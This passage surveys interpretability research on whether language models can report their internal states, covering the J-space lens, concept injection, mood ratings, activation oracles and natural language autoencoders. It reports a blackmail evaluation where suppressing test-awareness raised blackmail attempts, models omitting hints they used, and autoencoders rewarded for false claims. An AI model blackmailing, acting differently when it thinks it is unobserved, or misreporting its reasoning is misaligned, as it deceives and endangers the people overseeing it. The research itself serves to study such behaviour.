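A model can also do one thing and report another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but not named, and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model called the language French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo; before the swap, it had named Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency.

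However, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. Its reports and its answers to related questions followed the swap nearly every time across the passages, while its continuations hardly changed.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so a word can be in the J-space without having much to do with the model's task. Someone who saw "Spanish" there and concluded that it caused the model to write in Spanish would be making the kind of mistake Nisbett and Wilson described in people, who pick something plausible in their minds and call it the cause. The model's ordinary answer, "Spanish", correctly names the passage's language, but that answer alone doesn't show what keeps the next sentence in Spanish.

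One weakness of the set-up is that the swap covered only the tokens of the question and left the activations on the passage untouched. A model continuing the passage could have taken the language from those activations, possibly even from the J-space. It could have done the same when reporting the language and did not, so the two tasks clearly differ in what they rely on. But the model may still use the J-space somewhere when it continues a text in Spanish.

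The experiment on line length avoids this problem because the researchers applied the swap at every position, replacing any count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties. The line's length was almost never in the J-space while the model was only choosing where to break a line. The swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked how long the lines were, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number, but it did not move the line breaks.

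Swapping a number that isn't in the J-space should do very little, so the unchanged line breaks are unsurprising. But the model needs the length to break lines sensibly, so it must be using that information in a form that isn't ready to be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues can read what is in the J-space but have not found the mechanism that puts it there, so it is unknown how the number enters when a question requires it.

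### What usually stays outside

To survey the contents outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, they checked whether its direction pointed strongly at a handful of words or weakly at the whole vocabulary. One feature for limits pointed at "limit" and its equivalents in other languages, and was active on phrases such as "strictly positive". Most features pointed at nothing in particular. Among these were features for:

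- the loop variable in code that counts downwards
- the first digit of a page range in an academic citation
- section headers in academic papers

The J-space contained at most about 15% of the features at any layer, not counting those that simply push the model towards its next token. Autoencoders don't always divide a model's representations cleanly, so the exact share means little. But the examples outside the J-space are mostly syntax and bookkeeping, which a model needs at every token but rarely has to discuss.

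More familiar properties, such as tense, can also lie outside the J-space. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, but the word "past" ranked far down in the lens's output. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space on ordinary text, most of the model's predictions stayed the same. Those that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer about the passage, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

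Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether the J-space helps carry information across a gap. In one version, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which suppressing the J-space made the model worse at supplying the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other.

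Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space automatic, by analogy with the things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a model. This would make their main claim true by definition, since no automatic task could need the J-space. Ericsson and Simon's theory of thinking aloud had a similar problem, because its defenders could explain almost any effect of talking once it had been found. The claim is more useful if researchers can predict which tasks will need the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

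### One fact stored in two places

Whether a model can report a fact may depend on where and in what form the model stored it. In *Slot Machines* (2026), Bogdan and Lindsey studied how a model keeps track of several people and their traits. Suppose a story says that Alice is tall and then introduces Bob. The model stores Alice's trait in a "current-entity slot" in the activations at the words about her. It also copies the trait to the activations at the words about Bob, in a "prior-entity slot" that uses almost entirely different directions from the first slot.

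A simple probe can read "tall" from either slot. But the model used only the current-entity slot to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?" or to name the tall person. The copy in the other slot helped with questions about neighbouring people, such as who came after Alice or whether two people's traits conflicted.

The result resembles Gong's, in which a probe could read information that the models' answers hardly used. The copy does affect some of the model's words, because answers about who follows whom depend on it, but the model can't use it to answer a direct question about the trait. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their own findings, but the two distinctions may not coincide. Bogdan and Lindsey divided the information by its role in the story, and showing that the copy lies outside the J-space would take a further test.

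### What the lens builds in and leaves out

The lens defines reportable contents by their average effect on output words, so some of its success follows from that definition. The definition may also account for some of the evidence about the model's internal wiring. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next processing block amplified word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and that a few attention heads specialised in copying word directions between positions. They take this as evidence that the model broadcasts these contents to many of its parts.

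Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out that the lens should favour directions along which a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers and keeps a consistent form. Such a method would tend to find strongly amplified directions in any network that has them, so the amplification is weaker evidence for a workspace than it first appears. Ostrow takes no position on whether such directions form a global workspace. The swaps are harder to explain this way, because they changed the content of particular answers as predicted.

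The lens also misses concepts that lack a single-token name. In one test, the model read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, but the lens showed only "black". For photosynthesis, it showed only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens", which finds a direction for each of about 12,700 words from the activations just before the model would say them. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping only the first fragments of their names did not. The template lens also worked about as well on long names as on short ones, while the original lens did worse as names got longer.

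However, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the model's final answer instead of an intermediate step. At the final layer, it listed the model's actual next word among its top ten only 67% of the time, even when that word was in the lens's vocabulary. Failing to find a concept with either lens therefore doesn't show that the model isn't representing it or couldn't report it.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, which is a more basic gap. A ranked list containing "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't show who bit whom, and the model may answer that question using structure that such a list can't display. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model has some structure of this kind, with concepts assigned to roles, but their method treats the J-space as a loose collection of concepts. The lens can therefore help check whether a model had a concept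 in mind, but it is much less useful for checking a claim about how concepts were connected.

At some positions, the top words make no sense to people, and nobody knows whether they are noise or meaningful contents that lack good names. Errors matter more when researchers change an activation than when they read it. An imprecise direction for "spider" may still put the right word at the top of the list, but adding a lot of that direction to an activation also adds whatever else the direction contains.

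Interventions on longer answers are also harder to interpret. In the blackmail test, an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. The researchers removed about 28 directions for such words. In its written reasoning, the model then called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This may show that an unspoken suspicion had restrained it. But removing these directions also makes the words harder to write, and a model that never writes "this is a test" can't reason from that sentence later. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the unspoken state from the effect of the missing sentence.

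### Why the reportable contents might be words

People can hold an image or a planned movement in mind, but the J-space, as the lens finds it, consists of directions tied to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can act only by producing tokens. Later layers could use a format close to the vocabulary with little translation. They predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. Alternatively, the workspace may already hold non-verbal contents that a lens made from output words cannot find.

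If the first explanation is right, a model loses detail at a different stage from a witness. The witness recalls a face and then has to find words for it. A model's reportable contents are already close to words, so much of the loss would happen when information enters the J-space, before the model starts its answer. For example, the model told to imagine JavaScript as Python had the label "python" ready without the processing that real Python code produces.

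The comparison with human awareness has limits too. In the brain, the workspace sustains its contents through loops that feed activity back to earlier regions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that the evidence from Claude concerns a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't establish the feedback that several theories of consciousness require. Dehaene and Naccache call the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference, although they think successive layers, and the text the model writes and rereads, may partly make up for it. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection of commentaries, accept that the findings are important but are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. The swaps are still relevant to whether a model can report a given state, even if nothing in the model resembles awareness.

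### Tests on open models

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic's Claude models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The researchers released their code, and the method takes little enough computation for others to try, since an average over only ten texts already beat the older lenses. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the collected commentaries, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a smaller example and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

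Ostrow applied the lens to open models and found that it was better than standard methods at identifying the kind of direction his theory predicts. He also built a small transformer for an artificial prediction task in which he could control how consistent the relevant features were, and the lens responded as predicted. These results support the method more than the claim about report, because a lens can find meaningful directions in many models even if those directions are not the only route to the models' words.

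A test on Llama-70B comes closer to that claim. In an online comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors into J-space and non-J-space parts, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, then adding each part to the model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. The model denied every injection outside the J-space, even though those injections affected its processing. An online comment is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the experiments on Claude. It also means that a model's denial may be sincere but wrong, because the change can be in a part of its state that it doesn't report from.

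## Testing a model's self-reports by adding or removing a state

When Llama-70B denied noticing concepts outside its J-space, the denials were plainly wrong, because a researcher had just planted those concepts. Most self-reports don't come with such a check. If a model reports that it is thinking about elephants, researchers need another method to find out what it was representing, and that method can also be wrong. When an experimenter plants the state herself, she knows which answer would be true before she asks, and she can run the same text again without the planted state to see whether the report changes.

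*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that psychologists cannot set a particular representation in a person's brain, so they have to work through a stimulus. In the choice-blindness experiments, for instance, researchers could swap the photograph a person was holding, but they could not directly change his preference.

### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic applied this idea to Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The basic experiment has four steps:

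1. Get a vector for a word such as "bread" from the request "Tell me about bread", as Gurnee and colleagues did for "soccer".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another model judge whether the answer claims to notice a thought before naming it, and names it correctly.

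With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions. The standard Claude models never claimed to notice a thought in 100 control trials. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was very weak evidence that there hadn't been one. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so its success rate is a poor guide to what current models can do.

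The model detected injected concepts best when Lindsey injected them at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. When he injected a concept later than that, the model sometimes mentioned it without recognising it as an injected thought, or recognised it only after saying the word. At high injection strengths, the answers became incoherent. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also detected random vectors, but only when they were much stronger, and then on 9 of 100 trials.

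Even a successful report can be partly invented. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and added that it was "overly intense". Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected the injection and roughly identified it, but could not check the claim about intensity.

Injecting a concept might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by adding the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about it would be an easy way to do so. In another version of the experiment, the model could name any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect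 it. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

Some small models fail the first of these checks. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" whatever the question. The increase for questions about injected thoughts correlated at 0.999 with the increase for factual questions whose answer was "no". Researchers testing that model without such factual questions as a control could easily mistake a general push towards "yes" for self-knowledge.

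### Making a model think it meant to say "bread"

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states when nobody has mentioned injected thoughts. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model normally called the answer an accident. When he added the "bread" vector to the model's activations from before the forced answer, the model became more likely to say that it had meant to give that answer.

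Adding the same vector after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check what it was representing before the word appeared, not only whether the word fits the conversation. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. The layer that had worked best for detection was not effective here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

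After accepting the word, the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people did when they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. But the people had not preferred that face earlier, whereas the model did have a state resembling an intention to say "bread". Its claim to have meant the word therefore had some basis, although its explanation did not.

### When a prompt turns "no" into "yes"

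How well a model detects injections also depends on how the experimenter describes them. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection* with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They added a concept only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, and removed it before asking the question. The model had produced no steered text to read, so any correct answer had to come from the saved states of the opening exchange.

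When the prompt gave only a plain description of the experiment, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The document could have revealed an ability or merely made the model more willing to say "yes". Signal detection theory, which separated poor memory from caution in the line-up experiments, can help tell which. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. If only willingness had changed, correct detections should have risen from 0.3% to about 1%, but they rose to 39.9%, and sensitivity ($d'$) rose from roughly 0.1 to 2.2.

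The model also had the relevant information before it read the document. After injections, the researchers used the logit lens and found a strong "yes" at around layer 60 of 64, which faded in the last few layers. They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. The mutual information between the true concept and the model's choice was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it.

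A perfect score would be $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. Gaining 1.05 bits is like narrowing nine candidates down to four or five, and gaining 0.61 bits is like narrowing them to six. These figures come from layer 62, so they measure what the model could have reported, not what it said. With the document, the model picked "programming" and "truth" more than 95% of the time when they were correct, but it also often picked them when another answer was correct. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

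The document's explanation does not seem to be what helped. When the model was wrongly told that its weights had changed and then given the same document, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% for a correct description. Accuracy is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%. The model also scored 84% when given meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient".

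Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to deny having internal states. A question about tampering with the model's internals might trigger this denial, which a persuasive document could overcome and a vague question could avoid. As support, they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Macar, Yang and colleagues weakened Gemma3-27B's tendency to refuse requests by removing directions from its activations. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. However, the vague question is also easier, because a model with "cats" prominent in its activations can truthfully say that a concept seems salient without detecting that anyone put it there.

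In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%. The model reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. So the document appears to have uncovered an ability in Qwen, but in Llama it appears to have created a tendency to report injections whether or not they had occurred. Llama's answers after real injections, taken alone, would have suggested that it often detected them.

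### Noticing something odd

A model might detect that something is wrong without knowing what, as Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They found that models could detect an injection but could not reliably identify the concept, and often guessed common words instead. Claude also seems to have a default guess, "elephant". It was the most likely next word when Gurnee and colleagues began Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, although they had injected nothing. It was also one of the two most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to refuse less.

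The Qwen results show that a self-report can preserve at least some information about a state's content, since a general sense of oddness could not have helped the model choose among nine concepts. But detection and identification do not always go together. Information about the concept was highest with a prompt under which Qwen detected injections no better than chance.

In Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so a model that notices anything unusual will pass. To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model at length that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had done reasonably well at telling injections from normal trials, but they often reported injections in these trials too.

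The researchers then added prompt manipulation as a separate answer, but the models still could not reliably distinguish it from injection. In one version, Llama-3.1-70B correctly labelled 40% of the real injections and mislabelled another 38% as prompt manipulation. On 55% of the trials with an obsessive prompt, it answered that nothing had happened.

The experiment shows that these models were bad at telling where a disturbance came from, but it is less clear that they lacked access to the disturbance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that an obsessive prompt also changes a model's internal states, so a model could correctly detect the change but be wrong about its source. People make similar mistakes when they remember a detail but forget whether they saw it or heard about it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They object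 to calling the result awareness of injections, because the models would have given much the same answer without an injection.

### Asking a model to rate its mood

Injected concepts are artificial, and users are more likely to ask a model about states that arise in ordinary conversation. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rate its wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. They compared these ratings with probe measurements of contrasts such as happy versus sad in the model's activations.

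The model held 40 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user, on everyday topics such as meal planning. After every turn, the researchers asked the model for a rating in a separate copy of the conversation and compared it with the probe's reading from before the question. The ratings were never added to the original conversation, so they could not influence later turns. People can't be tested this way, and rating their confidence after one problem can change how they tackle the next.

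When the model simply gave its likeliest digit, it repeated the same one or few values whatever the probe showed. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an average from the probabilities of all ten digits:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability the model gives to digit $i$. If the model gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, it will answer "7", but the average is 7.4. If those probabilities changed to 80% and 20%, the answer would still be "7", but the average would fall to 7.2.

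These averages rose and fell with the probe readings, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76 for the four states. A rising curve fitted to the two measures explained between 12% and 54% of the variation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it explained about 93% in the best case. When the researchers steered the model along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected, so the link was causal.

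A user who sees only the digit gets almost none of this information, so the result is mainly useful to people with access to the probabilities. The method also lacks the main advantage of concept injection, a known correct answer, so a weak correlation may mean that either the ratings or the probe is poor. Steering a model towards happiness could make it more likely to answer a question about happiness with a high number, even if it registers nothing about its own state. The rating might also be guessable from the conversation alone, in which case the model would not need to look inward.

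According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report injected pain states. Its experiments are public so that others can repeat them on models that may respond differently. Given how much prompts affected the Qwen model, a missing report could mean that a model has no access to the injected state, or that its training makes it deny having one.

### Removing the words behind reports of experience

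Removing a state tests whether a report depends on it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness. While a model wrote, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position in layers 38 to 54. As in their other removal tests, they left in place the directions for the ten most likely next tokens.

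Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a flat, mechanical way. A language model graded the answers for experiential language, and the scores fell sharply. Scores stayed near normal after disturbances of the same size that did not target the J-space. They fell less on direct questions, such as what it was like to be the model at that moment, when the J-space was targeted. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed comparably.

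During normal narration, "thinking" had been among the top ten J-space words at 58% of the places the researchers checked, and "feeling" at 17%. Both were much less prominent among the model's likely next words, so the J-space was not just reflecting what the model was about to write.

The same thing happened when the models described other people, so the result does not necessarily mean that the researchers had removed an experience the model was describing. When asked to imagine someone opening a letter from a friend they had not heard from in years, or waiting by the phone for bad news, the altered models wrote something like a log of events. Their short stories also contained less experiential language, although graders rated the stories almost as highly as before.

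The removed directions therefore seem to help the model write about anyone's experience. This explains why the reports are vivid but doesn't show whether they are true. A novelist who lost the ability to imagine feelings would write flatter characters, but that wouldn't be evidence that the characters used to have feelings. Removing a state can show that a report depends on it, but researchers can't tell whether the report described the state correctly unless they already know what the state represents.

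### What should count as introspection

Some of the disagreement about these results is over what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a self-report is accurate and that the state it describes helped cause it. They chose this minimal definition partly because some philosophers think people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. On that view, a model that works out its temperature by reading its own sentence can still be introspecting.

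Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too permissive. They require a model's report to be more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. To show why, they had models write sentences at different temperatures and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models usually reported a high temperature when the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was.

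Overall, the reports were no more accurate than chance, so they would fail even the light definition. They were also no better than the judgements of a different model that read the same text. More importantly, the models seem to have judged the temperature by style, so they would be right only when the two happened to match.

Lindsey's definition is stricter than the causal one in two ways. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and the model must register that it has the thought before reporting it. In his example, researchers push a model towards the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that is now the most likely word. Asking whether it notices an injected thought is a harder test, because the push towards "love" does not by itself produce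 a "yes". He regards his results as only indirect evidence that models register a thought before reporting it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criteria and finds some support for this last one, since models process information about an internal state and regulate how it is expressed before they answer.

Singh and colleagues also ask for a representation that is about another internal state, and think that behaviour alone can't establish this. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large. It would be accurate, and its cause would be internal, but most people would hesitate to say that the rule was monitoring itself. The definitions therefore give different verdicts on the same two experiments:

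| Definition | What it requires | Judging temperature from one's own sentence | Detecting an injected concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report caused by the state | Counts, when accurate | Counts |
| Song and colleagues | An advantage over an outsider with the same resources | Does not count | Counts, because the text gives an outsider no clue |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, an internal cause, and a representation of having the thought | Does not count | Probably counts, but the last requirement has only indirect support |
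| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access, and a representation about another state | Does not count | Has privileged access, but the rest is unproven |

A model can lack privileged access to its internal states even in a test whose correct answers come from its activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. The model did well, which looked like knowledge of its internal states.

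But the sentences were about right and wrong, and the labels largely followed their meaning. When Singh and colleagues used labels from a direction unrelated to the meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the input, before the model had processed it, was at least as accurate as the model.

They found the same problem in a study of how models weigh what they learned in training against false information in a prompt. Models had to predict which of three groups their own internal reaction fell into, and were right between 42% and 54% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right between 50% and 57% of the time. The models' success is therefore no evidence of introspection, though they may not have used the same shortcut as the classifier.

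### Training models to explain themselves

Training might make models better at reporting their states. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that resembles the study of people choosing homes. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between items such as flats or fridges using random weights for five attributes, without stating the weights. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice.

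The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their own choices. The models also had no record of their earlier choices to consult. However, the training may have stored a fact about their preferences, such as "I care about size", and the models may have recalled that fact later without observing their decisions as they made them.

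Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to report on their internal workings more directly. They set three tasks, using the results of standard interpretability methods as the correct answers:

- describe the kind of text that activates a given internal feature
- predict how the output would change if researchers replaced an activation with one from a different sentence
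- predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint

They then compared training a model to explain itself with training a different model to explain it. On the last two tasks, the model being explained was Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen got 64% of the activation questions and 83% of the hint questions exactly right, compared with 54% and 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen scored 5% and 9%, and it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the answer actually changed in about half. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely mention the hints they use.

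Llama-3.1-8B also explained its own activations better than a Llama with 70 billion parameters did. On whole activations, its descriptions scored about 50 out of 100 at predicting where in a text the activation pattern would be strong, compared with 34 for the best version of the larger model. It also needed little training data, reaching between 71% and 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the examples.

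Singh and colleagues object that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture. A model already computes with its own activations, while a different model first has to learn to interpret them, so the first model will do better even if it has no special ability to observe itself. Some of Li and colleagues' own results support this and suggest that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The large Llama's score on whole activations rose from 13 to 34 when the researchers first trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into a form closer to the large model's.

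The objection is weaker for the hint task, where the explaining model received only text and did not have to interpret another model's activations. Qwen's advantage was also largest on this task. But it may have succeeded by working out what it would answer without the hint, which is easier for a near-copy of the model than for a different model. This would count as privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense, because a third party could not make the same prediction with as little computation. Qwen would still be predicting what the model would do, without observing how the hint had affected the model's actual answer.

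## Translating a model's activations into text and back

To avoid questioning a model about itself, researchers can have a second model describe its activations, though the second model can invent details too.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains how one version works. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation $h$ to the residual stream $r$ at the placeholder, having first rescaled $h$ to the same length as $r$:

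$$r \leftarrow r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The oracle then writes its answer in the ordinary way.

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They might give a model a hidden instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, save an activation from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to describe what the model is doing. Nobody has such answers for the states researchers most want to learn about, so researchers have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to those states.

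A question to an oracle can suggest an answer, just as a follow-up question to the model itself can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers had trained their oracles on a single narrow dataset, so a better-trained oracle might do this less.

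### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a text description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If it comes close, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation. The researchers build and train the pair as follows:

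1. They run the target model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, on ordinary text and record activations at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale every activation to length 1.
2. They make the verbaliser from a copy of the target model. A fixed prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets.
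3. They make the reconstructor from another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.
4. They give both models a warm start. A fresh copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
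5. They continue with reinforcement learning. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

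Here $AV$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is a description it writes and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This training takes a lot of computation. Raising the score of a pair for the open model Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical if the transcript is longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

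The loss doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. The pair could score well by using a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished pairs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

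The verbaliser could also quote the text that the target model was reading. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, saw more quoting when they gave the verbaliser activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions then repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard method. Copying a few words can be enough to get much of a good score, since a reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the source instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

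### Reliable themes and invented details

The descriptions can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, which the descriptions had mentioned well before the reply and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language, and the descriptions hardly mentioned other foreign languages. They suspected faulty training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in the original language. Using an oracle would have been hard because someone would have had to think of the right question to ask it.

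However, the descriptions contain many false claims about the text. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the Opus 4.6 descriptions, about 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about finer details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

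They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

An invented example shows how a false sentence can help. Suppose a model is reading a lemon cake recipe without nuts, and the average squared distance in the denominator of the FVE formula is 0.80. For simplicity, the table applies the formula to a single activation.

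| Description (invented) | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a baking recipe. It calls for almonds." | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "It calls for almonds." (true sentence removed) | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| "This is a baking recipe." (false sentence removed) | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| "This is a baking recipe. It calls for walnuts." | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The true sentence raises the score more than the false one does, as in the real experiment. But the false one still raises it, because mentioning almonds suggests baking, and changing the almonds to walnuts doesn't affect the score. A verbaliser would therefore get a reward for writing about almonds.

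In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, descriptions became less accurate during training while the reconstructions improved. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. The experimenters also trained a pair on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Denamganaï points out that this pair reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the standard pair's 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly and stayed near its theme, which may have given the reconstructor enough information.

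### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

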